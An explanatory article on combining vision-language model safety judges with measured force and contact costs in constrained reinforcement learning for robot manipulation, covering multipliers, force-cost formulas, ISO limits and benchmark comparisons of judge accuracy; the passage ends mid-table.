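# Combining semantic judge costs with physically measured robot costs

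## Two kinds of safety cost and how training uses them

Engineers who train robots under safety constraints give the robot's control program rewards for completing its task and costs for unsafe behaviour. Semantic costs are based on how a written rule or an AI model interprets a situation, while physical costs are based on contact, force or damage that instruments measure. If a robot needs both kinds, engineers must combine them, and the method they choose affects which faults training removes.

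A robot arm might carry a glass of water over an open laptop and then set the glass down hard on the far side of the desk. A force sensor in the wrist detects the hard landing but not the danger of holding water above the keyboard, because the glass weighs the same there as anywhere else. A vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text together) can score a picture of the glass above the laptop as dangerous. But a picture doesn't record force, so a hard landing that breaks nothing may look much like a soft one.

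The water and laptop example comes from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* by Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They compare it with a dry sponge, which the robot may carry over the same laptop along the same path. They also point out that such unsafe regions are not necessarily "visible", because the air above a laptop contains no object for a collision checker to detect. Their system works while the robot moves, using a language model to list unsafe relations and a filter to correct the arm's commands. Constrained training instead turns this kind of knowledge into a numerical safety cost.

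### The policy, the reward and the budget

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies, models that turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions, increasingly control robot arms. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) writes such a policy as π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), the probability of action a at time step t given the observations o up to t and the instruction l. The observations are camera images and, on some robots, joint positions and velocities. The actions may be gripper velocities, joint torques or a short sequence of future commands issued together.

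Most of these policies first learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task many times, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrators' actions. If the demonstrators kept water away from electronics, the policy will probably learn to do the same, but the training objective has no safety term to enforce this.

Reinforcement learning adds feedback on the policy's own behaviour. At each time step, the policy acts in a simulator or on a robot and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. An episode is one run from start to finish, and training shifts the policy towards actions that raise the total reward per episode.

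Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does harm may not prevent the harm. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if doing so lets it earn more than 100 points elsewhere, or if the penalty is badly scaled. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLA policies inside a learned video simulator, adds that with a fixed penalty the outcome depends on a hand-picked weight, and high-reward behaviour can stay attractive even when it exceeds the intended limit on harm.

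The usual remedy keeps a second account. A cost is a number that training charges to the policy at a time step for unsafe behaviour, apart from the task reward. A budget is the largest expected total cost per episode that the policy may run up. The mathematical frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step: it consists of states, actions, the probability that one state follows another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its budget. In Bista's general form the problem is to

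maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i,

where R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is that cost's budget. (Most papers also discount later steps slightly, which changes nothing important in what follows.) A policy that exceeds any one of its budgets drops out of the comparison, whatever its reward.

Budgets from different papers are not comparable, because each is set in the units of its own cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), which uses simulated cars rather than robot arms, allows 25 units of cost per episode. *SafeDojo* allows 0.2, because its cost for an episode is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities and so cannot exceed 1. The difference in units makes it awkward for two costs to share one budget.

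### The multiplier

Gradient-based training has no simple way to respect a hard line, so the standard workaround puts a price on each cost. That price is the multiplier, written λ (lambda): the weight on a cost during training, which rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. The policy then maximises

R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ).

Since the budget dᵢ does not depend on what the policy does, this amounts to collecting, at every step, the reward minus λ times the cost. After each batch of episodes the multiplier moves too:

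λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)).

The term in brackets is the average cost minus the budget, and α is a small step size. The multiplier rises when the average cost is over budget and falls when it is under. The max keeps the multiplier from going below zero, where the policy would be rewarded for doing harm. *SafeDojo* uses a step size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.2, so a batch with an average cost of 0.6 raises the multiplier by 0.02, and a batch with an average cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005.

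An example from Bista shows how the multiplier affects the behaviour of a drone serving a communications network, where the cost is delay. One move brings 5.2 more reward than average and 1.4 more cost. Hovering brings 2.8 more reward and only 0.2 more cost. At a multiplier of 4, the first move nets 5.2 − 5.6 = −0.4 and hovering nets 2.0, so training makes the first rarer and the second more common. At a multiplier of 1, the figures would be 3.8 and 2.6, and training would favour the first move. Bista calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The policy can exceed its cost budget while the multiplier is still rising, and a multiplier that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious.

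A constraint on expected cost has a more basic limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the constraint bounds the cumulative cost of a whole trajectory and guarantees nothing at any individual state. The expectation also averages across episodes. Nine episodes with zero cost and one with a cost of 30 average exactly 3, so together they meet a budget of 3.

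*MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated dexterous hands, therefore adds a second limit on the same cost, this one for the worst single step. It tracks the highest cost so far in the episode and counts only the amount by which a new step exceeds it. If the costs are 1, 4, 2 and 5, the counted amounts are 1, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 5, the maximum. An ordinary budget on this sum can then bound the peak, though in this form only on average over episodes.

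### Where a cost comes from

These methods do not depend on the source of the cost, which in practice is a written rule, a model judge or a measurement.

A written rule is a condition in code, such as the gripper holding an open container above an electronic device. Such a rule takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and can be read by anyone, but it covers only the cases its writer thought of. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) regard a full list of such constraints as infeasible. Their examples suggest why, since they include hazards as specific as giving whole blueberries to a twelve-month-old baby or putting a blanket down on a space heater. Applying a rule also requires identifying the objects involved. A simulator can provide this information directly, while a robot in a kitchen has to work it out from its cameras.

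A judge is a vision-language model that scores images or short videos of the robot for safety. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, found free-form verdicts from such models too noisy and inconsistent for stable training, so they break the question up. For two of their navigation tasks the judge rates each frame from 0 to 1 on five points:

- how close the nearest obstacle is
- whether the robot is heading towards it
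- whether the robot is touching it now
- how much of it is hidden from view
- how much room is left to manoeuvre

The severity of the frame is a weighted sum of the five ratings, with a maximum of 19. A judge can respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also be wrong about situations that a simple rule would have got right.

A physical cost is a number that software computes from measured contact, force, torque or damage, on a robot or in a simulator. The simplest version assigns a cost of 1 to every time step in which the force at the wrist exceeds a limit. Somebody has to choose that limit, and *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) notes that the same contact can fail under a tight limit and pass under a looser one. The cost can also come too late. Tetteh and Fleming observe that in common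 driving benchmarks the collision cost stays at zero until impact, even as a car closes on a barrier.

A semantic cost, by contrast, depends on what a situation means, and either a rule or a judge can assign it. Some costs are both semantic and physical, because written rules often label an event that a simulator has already detected. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a "corner" rule that assigns a cost when the simulator reports a collision and little of the space around the robot is reachable. Its "blind spot" rule assigns a cost for a collision with an object that was in the camera's view earlier but no longer is. Both rules require a collision, whereas water passing over a laptop involves no contact event.

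Semantic judges can also estimate physical events. The judge in *ShieldVLA* uses appearance, not a contact sensor, to rate whether the robot is touching an obstacle. The cost in *SafeDojo* is harder to classify. A small network, trained on simulated collisions, predicts the probability of contact before it happens, so the cost is perhaps best described as a forecast of a measurement.

Sinha and colleagues reach a similar view by considering hazards. They define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states and semantic safety as respecting common-sense constraints about the world, but they say there is no clear separation between the two. Hazards lie on a spectrum with two axes, how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. A hard landing is near one end, since the force peaks at once and needs little interpretation, and a blanket on a heater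 is near the other. Water over a laptop is probably somewhere in between, because a spill does its damage quickly but may never happen.

For training, it seems more useful to ask what has to happen before a cost rises above zero, because two costs with different names may both stay at zero until the same collision occurs.

Robot developers can partly avoid the problem at deployment by using different software for each concern. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its robot models, separates semantic safety from physical safety, which includes keeping contact forces within safe limits. It describes using lower-level controllers for hard physical constraints. The two concerns are harder to separate in training, because both costs act on the same policy and can favour different behaviour.

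### The desk again, with numbers

Suppose that in one episode the robot moves several glasses of water from one side of the desk to the other. The physical cost is 1 for each time step in which the wrist force exceeds its limit. The semantic cost is 1 for each time step in which the judge finds water above electronics. The designer sets a physical budget of 3 and a semantic budget of 8 per episode. Two candidate policies earn the same reward and incur these expected costs:

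| | Physical cost per episode | Semantic cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 3 | 8 |
| Policy A | 2 | 8 |
| Policy B | 9 | 1 |

Policy A sets the glasses down gently but often takes the shorter path over the laptop. Policy B nearly always goes around the laptop but sets the glasses down hard.

A designer who has both costs can combine them in four ways. A summed budget adds the costs and applies one budget and one multiplier to the total, as Zhang and colleagues do with the costs from their rules. Separate budgets give each cost its own budget and multiplier, and usually its own critic, a network that predicts how much of that cost is still to come. Calibration uses one signal to correct the other, typically by adjusting the judge's scores until they match the observed frequency of unsafe outcomes. Priority ranks the costs. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example,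 minimises several safety costs in order of importance before optimising the reward.

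## What contact, force and damage measurements register

The physical cost in the desk example counted the time steps in which the force at the wrist exceeded a limit. That number depends on where the force sensor is mounted, the formula that converts its readings into a cost, and the limit. A different choice for any of these can change which of two impacts receives the higher cost.

### The instruments

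A wrist force-torque sensor sits between the arm and the gripper. It measures the force along three axes and the torque about each, and commercial models deliver from about a hundred to several thousand readings a second. It registers any load that passes through the wrist, such as a gripper hitting a shelf or a held glass landing hard on a desk. An elbow that knocks over a lamp barely affects the readings. A crushing grip barely affects them either, because the fingers press on the object with opposite forces that cancel before they reach the wrist. The raw reading also includes the weight and inertia of the gripper and whatever it holds. Software has to subtract these, and if it assumes the wrong weight, the leftover force looks like contact.

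Many arms estimate outside forces from their joints instead. Software calculates the torque each joint should need for the current motion, compares it with the measured torque or motor current, and attributes the difference to contact. This covers the whole arm, including the elbow, but errors in the friction or payload model cause errors in the estimate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a simpler signal, the gap between the arm's commanded and actual positions. In slow, steady contact that gap can track force. Otherwise it also reflects payload, friction and delay. Joint-based estimates can still be fast. *ForceDelta-VLA* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recorded them 100 times a second, compared with 30 camera images a second.

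Tactile skin is a layer of touch sensors, usually on the fingertips and sometimes along the arm. It registers where contact occurs and how hard the fingers squeeze, and it responds to very light touches. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), which trains a simulated arm to push objects, sets its touch sensors to trigger at 0.1 newtons (N) and its force-torque sensor to trigger at 50 N. Some fingertips contain a small camera that films a soft pad as it deforms. These camera-based sensors run at roughly video rate, and electrical skins can be faster. Tactile skin does not register contact with parts of the robot it doesn't cover.

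A simulator needs no instrument to measure contact forces, because its physics engine already computes them to move the objects. Training code can log each force at every step, with the names of the two bodies involved. However, the simulated physics can distort these forces. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that its engine, MuJoCo, resolves contact once per step, which smooths out brief impacts and makes the size of a peak partly an artefact of the simulation.

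Inspection after the episode looks directly for harm, such as a cracked glass, a dented drawer or water in the laptop. No force sensor can register the water. But inspection gives only one result per episode, does not show which step caused the damage, and may miss a hairline crack or a worn gearbox. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulation framework from the University of Texas at Austin, offers a faster substitute. It converts contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquid into mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. Each object has a health score from 0 to 100, and a run counts as safe only if every object stays above 95. According to Fan and colleagues, the developers set each object's damage parameters by hand, so the scores can be no more accurate than those settings.

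### From a force trace to a cost

Suppose a wrist sensor takes a reading every 10 milliseconds and records these forces in newtons:

0, 5, 60, 5, 0, 0, 15, 25, 25, 25, 25, 15, 0

The trace contains two impacts, a short knock that reaches 60 N and a longer push that holds at 25 N. The designer has set a limit of 20 N. Writing fₜ for the force at step t, five common formulas give these totals:

| Cost | Formula | Knock | Push | Higher cost |
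|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact yes/no | 1 for each step with fₜ above 1 N | 3 | 6 | Push |
| Steps above the limit | 1 for each step with fₜ above 20 N | 1 | 4 | Push |
| Excess above the limit | Sum of max(0, fₜ − 20) | 40 N | 20 N | Knock |
| Peak | Largest fₜ | 60 N | 25 N | Knock |
| Impulse | Sum of fₜ × 0.01 s | 0.7 N·s | 1.3 N·s | Push |

A policy that replaces knocks with pushes therefore improves under two of the formulas and gets worse under the other three. The right formula depends on the harm. A brittle glass breaks when the peak force is too high, so the peak or excess formula suits it best. Impulse matters more for an object that might slide or topple, because it equals the momentum the robot transfers to the object.

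Changing the limit can also reverse the ranking. If the designer lowers it to 10 N, the excess becomes 50 for the knock and 70 for the push, so the push has the higher cost. At 30 N, the push has zero cost under either formula that uses the limit.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) recommends bounding the force's rate of change as well as its magnitude and impulse. The knock is much worse than the push by rate of change, since its force jumps by 55 N between two readings and the push's force never changes by more than 15 N.

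Excess force is a popular choice of cost in reinforcement learning. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) penalizes it and traces the idea to FORGE, an assembly method that also gives the policy the permitted force as an input. Peak force is harder to use because a maximum is not a sum of per-step values. One solution is the *MDPO* method described earlier, which adds a cost only when there is a new maximum.

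The timing of the readings also matters. A VLA policy may act only 20 times a second, or once every five readings in this trace. If the training code takes one reading per action, it keeps the first, sixth and eleventh values, which are 0, 0 and 25, and misses the knock. Storing the largest force since the last action avoids this with almost no extra computation.

### Eight limits applied to existing policies

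Fan and colleagues applied limits of this kind to 24 VLA policies that other groups had trained. The policies ran in two established sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO (a robot arm at a table) and RoboCasa-365 (a mobile robot in a kitchen). The benchmark leaves the tasks unchanged and scores the recorded runs.

It has eight families of limits. For each signal behind them, Fan and colleagues also worked out what a real robot would need in order to measure it. The last column condenses their assessment:

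| Scored family | Limit | Measurement on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Arm or gripper against furniture | 200 N | Estimate from joint torque or motor current, after calibration |
| Held object against furniture | 200 N | Wrist force-torque sensor, corrected for the object's weight |
| Peak force over all contacts | 200 N | The larger of the two values above, with partial coverage |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | Extra equipment, such as motion capture or several cameras |
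| Tilt of a held object in transport | 15° | Wrist orientation while the grip holds, otherwise a camera |
| Slip of a held object | 2 cm downwards | Gripper height and contact flag, with a camera after release |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | Standard joint sensors or motor current |
| Arm touching itself | None allowed | Joint positions and a geometric model of the arm |

Each limit applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, the tilt limit is off for putting a wine bottle into a rack, which requires tilting the bottle.

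Policies that usually completed their tasks still often broke limits. Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of their runs but broke at least one limit in 18 to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, between 38 and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a limit. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its runs but ranked sixth of nine for safety. The tasks probably explain some of these violations. In the task of moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which may mean that the task as posed needs forceful contact.

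A yes/no verdict does not distinguish a 201 N contact from a 500 N one, so the benchmark adds a severity score. For force, the score is the peak's excess over 200 N divided by 200 N, capped at 1. A peak of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 400 N or more scores 1. In the kitchen, the policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the worst average severity, so a designer who minimises the number of violations may end up with more severe ones.

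In runs that exceeded a force limit, the longest violation typically lasted one control step (50 ms) on the table and at most four (200 ms) in the kitchen, while a displaced or tilted object typically stayed that way for more than a second. A cost that counts steps in violation would therefore penalize a nudged cup far more than a violent collision, unless the designer scales the two differently.

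Fan and colleagues used the benchmark's verdicts to train a policy called π0.5. They collected 1,577 of its successful runs, of which 202 were unsafe, and trained it to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting position. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs. Nearly all the unsafe successes had moved a bystander object by more than 5 mm. Bystander movement is the only signal in the table that no sensor on the robot supplies, so a real robot with excellent force sensing but no object tracking could not have produced most of those training labels.

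The peak-force family has a related gap. In simulation it covers every pair of bodies, including two scene objects that touch neither the robot nor anything it holds. Suppose the gripper nudges a bottle off a shelf and the bottle lands on a glass table. The simulator logs the landing and penalizes the policy for it. On a real robot, the wrist sensor and the joint estimates register only the nudge, perhaps 2 N, because the bottle is no longer touching the arm when it hits the table. Fan and colleagues call this a structural gap and propose either putting instruments on the objects or reporting the measure for a smaller set of contacts.

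The gap could mislead training that starts in simulation and continues on hardware. The measured cost might fall when training moves to hardware only because the instruments there register less than the simulator does. A camera would show the bottle falling, which is one reason to add a model judge, although judges also make errors.

Fan and colleagues also ran 40 trials on a real low-cost arm without usable force sensing, and one of them labelled the videos for slips and displaced objects. Four of the 26 successful trials were unsafe because the object slipped or fell early, although it still ended up in the box. Including failed trials, the grip failed in 6 of the 28 trials where the robot lifted its target. None of the simulated tabletop runs exceeded the slip limit. The video criterion was looser than the simulated one, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that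 simulated grasps hold better than real ones.

### Where the limits come from

The 200 N limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2016). The specification sets a maximum force and pressure for contact with each region of the body, although the simulated scenes contain no people.

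Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these numbers to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which comes well before serious injury. The specification allows at least double the force for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. Most force violations in SafeVLA-Bench were shorter than that, so by the specification's logic 400 N might be the fairer limit for them. The benchmark uses 400 N only as the point where severity reaches its maximum.

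The specification also converts a force limit into a speed limit. Treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v into a body part of mass m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the soft tissue. When the spring is most compressed, both masses move together, and conservation of momentum implies that it has absorbed an energy of

½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

A spring under force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

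v_max = F_max / √(μk).

With masses of 3 kg and 1 kg, a stiffness of 30,000 N/m and a force limit of 200 N, the reduced mass μ is 0.75 kg and the speed limit is 200/150, or about 1.3 metres per second. The speed limit is useful for training because a cost on speed near a person, unlike a cost on force, can rise before impact.

The current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025 and incorporated most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2011 edition did not deal with collaborative robots and that ISO/TS 15066 filled this gap five years later. The contact limits, which Zanella and colleagues found unchanged, are now in Annex M. This annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance rather than requirements.

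The biomechanical limits in ISO's 2016 specification may change. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes most of them as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. ISO lists the specification as due for revision, and work on new biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry at DIN, the German standards body.

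The 2025 standard does not cover household robots. Its catalogue entry excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access (ISO, 2025). The designer of a kitchen robot can borrow the limits, as Fan and colleagues did, but the standard does not establish that they suit a kitchen. The choice of limit greatly affects the results. Lowering it from 200 N to 100 N reduces the average share of safe kitchen runs from 49% to 26%, and raising it to 500 N increases the share to 77%.

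Objects have no comparable table. A designer can load samples until they break, ask the manufacturer, or guess. Fan and colleagues list an alternative limit of 50 N for fragile held objects, and Zhang, Dai and colleagues give the example instruction to keep the force on a cable below 5 N. Force is only a proxy for damage, so a single limit cannot work well for every object. A force of 30 N, roughly the weight of three litres of water, may crack an egg but does not damage a chopping board.

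The force threshold also depends on the shape of the contact. At the deltoid muscle of the shoulder, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports a threshold of about 272 N for a cylinder and 168 N for a wedge. A force of 200 N is below the threshold for the cylinder but above the one for the wedge, and a wrist sensor cannot distinguish the two shapes.

Setting force limits for particular objects would make the force cost more accurate, but the training code would then have to identify the object, as it must when applying a written rule. On a real robot, the physical cost can therefore be wrong if the code misidentifies the object, even when the force is measured carefully.

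### Policies that cannot sense force

A force cost can penalize a policy for something its inputs do not reveal. Suppose a robot is pushing a plug into a socket. Half the time the plug is aligned and a firm push incurs no penalty, but the other half it has jammed and the same push exceeds the force limit by 40 N. The gripper hides the contact, so the camera images look alike in both cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *ForceRFT* that visually similar configurations can involve different forces and need different corrections.

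If the policy receives only images and cannot tell whether the plug is sliding or jammed, training uses the average excess force for pushing across both cases, which is 20 N. As the multiplier rises, the policy learns to push less often in both cases, even when the plug is sliding and pushing would harmlessly finish the task. A policy that also receives the wrist force can keep pushing when the plug slides and back off when it jams.

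Dong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence from real robots that force input lowers contact force. They compared several policies on nine tasks, including inserting a USB plug and wiping a whiteboard, with 20 trials per policy and task. In their system, ForceDelta-VLA, a slow network proposes a motion about five times a second and a small, fast network adjusts it using recent force readings. The average peak forces in successful trials were:

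| Policy | Force input | Peak, one arm | Peak, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | 18.9 N | 20.4 N |
| ForceVLA | Yes | 16.0 N | 16.8 N |
| ForceDelta-VLA | Yes, with fast corrections | 11.8 N | 12.5 N |

The policy without force input pressed hardest, and ForceDelta-VLA's peak forces were about 26% below those of ForceVLA. These policies differ in more than their inputs, so a test within one system is more informative. On a subset of four tasks, Dong and colleagues switched off only the force correction in the trained system. Peak force rose by 3.7 N with one arm and 4.3 N with two, and the success rate fell by 15 and 17.5 percentage points, respectively.

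All of these policies learned by imitation, with no force cost. The experiment therefore supports the first half of the argument, that a policy needs force information to keep forces low, but it does not test the effect on constrained training. The averages also omit failed trials, some of which ended with a jammed plug.

Other imitation experiments also found that policies do worse without force input. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), a policy without force input failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 times for the policy with full force input. *ShapeForce* (2025) found that policies without a force signal repeat an average of the demonstrated motions, and their success at wiping a whiteboard fell below 30%. A simple contact flag may not be enough either. In *DexForce* (2025), full six-axis readings gave higher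 success on all six tasks than a yes/no signal for each fingertip.

The closest test in reinforcement learning is the simulated pushing task in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*. Without force or touch sensors, the policy had the lowest success rate and sometimes finished by shoving the object to its target with a large force. The sensor readings also appear to have been part of the reward, so this comparison probably cannot separate the benefit of sensing force from the benefit of penalizing it.

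Xie and Correll (2025), in *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models*, are more sceptical about dedicated sensors. They conclude from their survey that current imitation policies rarely perform well enough for force to truly matter, with exceptions such as peg insertion and delicate objects, and that a robot can often infer force from other signals. For example, an arm that lags behind its commanded position is probably pressing on something. A policy that receives its joint positions and recent commands may therefore have enough information to learn from a cost on slow, steady pushing. A policy that acts 20 times a second cannot react in time to a knock lasting 30 milliseconds, even with a perfect sensor, and can only learn to approach more slowly.

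## How often judges and measurements disagree

When training uses both a judge and a sensor, each moment of robot behaviour falls into one of four cases:

| | Sensor above its limit | Sensor below its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alarmed | The gripper knocks over a wine bottle. The wrist force jumps and the camera shows the bottle falling. | The arm carries a glass of water over a laptop. The wrist sensor registers only the weight of the glass. |
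| Judge not alarmed | A plug jams in its socket behind the gripper. The force passes its limit, but the images look like a normal insertion. | The arm carries a dry sponge over the laptop and sets it down gently. |

In these examples both signals are correct about what they cover, but errors can produce the same four cases. The judge may raise a false alarm because the arm passes behind a bottle and overlaps it in the image. The measured force may exceed its limit only because the software subtracted the wrong payload. The robot may also have done harm when neither signal raises an alarm. Fingers that squeeze a glass too hard can crack it without affecting the wrist sensor and may hide the crack from the camera.

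### Disagreements without a contradiction

The judge and the wrist sensor disagree about the water because they respond to different harms, and neither is wrong. A better sensor of the same type would still disagree with the judge. Training the judge to match the sensor would only remove a useful warning.

Timing can also create a disagreement. Suppose the judge flags the gripper's approach to a bottle one second before the gripper hits it, but misses the impact itself. A frame-by-frame comparison counts a judge-only alarm and then a sensor-only alarm, while a comparison of whole events counts one agreement. The judge may also keep flagging the fallen bottle after the force has returned to zero.

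Different thresholds also cause disagreements. If the judge's prompt forbids any contact with the bottle and the force limit is 20 N, a 5 N brush violates only the judge's rule, even though the sensor registered the touch.

A judge's answer and a physical measurement contradict each other only if they cover the same harm over the same period and use the same threshold. For example, if the judge's answer is that the gripper did not touch the bottle between seconds two and three, but a contact sensor registered a touch then, at least one of them is wrong.

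### Eleven judges against a contact log

A simulator allows a fairly clean test because it records contact directly, and researchers can put nearly the same definition of a violation in the judge's prompt. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) ran such a test on eleven vision-language models in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*.

The policy π0.5 performed tabletop tasks in 5,000 recorded runs, with a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book nearby. The judge's prompt named one or two of these objects as things to avoid. A frame counted as a violation if the simulator's log showed the robot touching a named object, directly or through something it held or pushed, or if the object had toppled. The log recorded contact but not force, so the test shows whether judges can detect a touch but not how well they can judge its force.

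The judges saw an outside view and a wrist view side by side, in three formats: 500 single frames, half of them violations; 500 pairs of frames, from which the judge picked the safer one; and 276 windows of ten frames, each covering about a second. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Frames: accuracy | Frames: violations caught | Frames: harmless ones passed | Pairs: accuracy | Windows: accuracy | Windows: violations caught |
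|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 95.2 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0 | 52.8 | 91.2 | 65.2 | 54.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | 33.2 | 94.8 | 52.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6 | 85.6 | 35.6 | 50.0 | 34.1 | 5.8 |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 53.6 | 9.2 | 98.0 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.4 | 30.0 | 74.8 | 54.4 | 40.2 | 23.3 |
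| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 50.8 | 1.6 | 100 | 50.0 | 31.5 | 0 |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 50.6 | 1.2 | 100 | 50.0 | 31.5 | 0 |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 50.0 | 0 | 100 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 31.5 | 0 |

For Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the best judge on single frames, these rates correspond to 141 frames where both the judge and the log indicated a violation, 238 where neither did, 109 where only the log did, and 12 where only the judge did. The judge and the log therefore disagreed on 24% of frames, and in nine out of ten disagreements the judge had missed a violation.

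That ratio depends on the even split between violations and harmless frames. If only 20 frames in 1,000 contained a violation and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would miss about 9 violations and raise about 47 false alarms, so most disagreements would be false alarms. A judge that looks too lenient on a balanced test set can therefore look too strict in ordinary operation.

Some of the 12 judge-only alarms may not be errors. The prompt defined an object that the robot had displaced as a violation even after the arm moved away, whereas the labels covered only current contact and toppling.

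Five of the eleven models passed at least 98% of harmless frames but caught fewer than 10% of violations. A cost from such a judge would stay near zero whatever the robot did. RoboBrain2.0-32B had the opposite bias and flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless frames. Its cost would be high for careful and careless policies alike, so it would provide little training signal.

About two thirds of the windows contained a violation, so a judge that always reported one would have scored 68% accuracy, higher than any of the models. The share of violations caught is more informative than accuracy, and for Gemini it fell from 56.4% on single frames to 37.6% on windows. Extra frames did not make contact easier to detect, perhaps because a window counted as a violation even if contact occurred in only one of its ten frames.

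Many errors probably begin with basic perception. Tabbara and colleagues also asked the models which object the gripper was holding and which was closest to it. Gemini answered the first question correctly 74% of the time and the second 73% of the time. The next best model identified the closest object only 52% of the time, and a judge that cannot identify the nearest object will struggle to tell whether the gripper is touching it. Tabbara and colleagues decided that current judges were not reliable enough to define failures and trained their own safety filter on distances from the simulator.

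### Warnings before the event

A judge that misses contact might still be useful if it recognises danger beforehand. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can do this, using recordings of real mobile robots, in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. The recordings show navigation, so the hazards are people and obstacles near a moving base, not forces at a gripper.

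Three case studies supplied 34,912 frames: HuRoN, with a robot moving among people indoors; a PAL Robotics TIAGo robot, also indoors; and CrowdBot, with a robot in outdoor crowds. Bumper signals and measured distances determined whether each frame was safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Three open-weight models of seven to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, then classified the frames. By the standards of late 2026, these models are small and Qwen2.5-VL is old, so stronger models may do better.

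Qwen was the most accurate model, classifying 72 to 73% of the frames correctly from camera images alone. But 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No configuration of any model caught more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. With its longest image history, Qwen caught 31% of the potentially unsafe frames but none of the unsafe ones, and it raised a false alarm on 8% of the safe frames.

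Different thresholds may explain part of this. A person 0.55 metres away made a frame unsafe in HuRoN but only potentially unsafe in CrowdBot. The prompt left out distances because they would have revealed the labelling rule, so the judge had to guess how close counted as "extreme proximity".

Farooq and colleagues varied the history from 2 to 32 frames and found no length that suited every model. When Qwen also received distance and motion data, its accuracy was highest with about 30 frames. InternVL, using images alone, scored 66% with 2 frames and 54% with 32. The length made little difference for LLaVA.

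The results look different when the unit is an event. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, and an answer of "potentially unsafe" beforehand counted as a warning. A warning was actionable if it left time to react and brake, plus a safety margin, but did not come too far ahead. With up to five seconds of extra lead time allowed, three of the configurations performed as follows:

| Judge and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
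|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames with distance and motion data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

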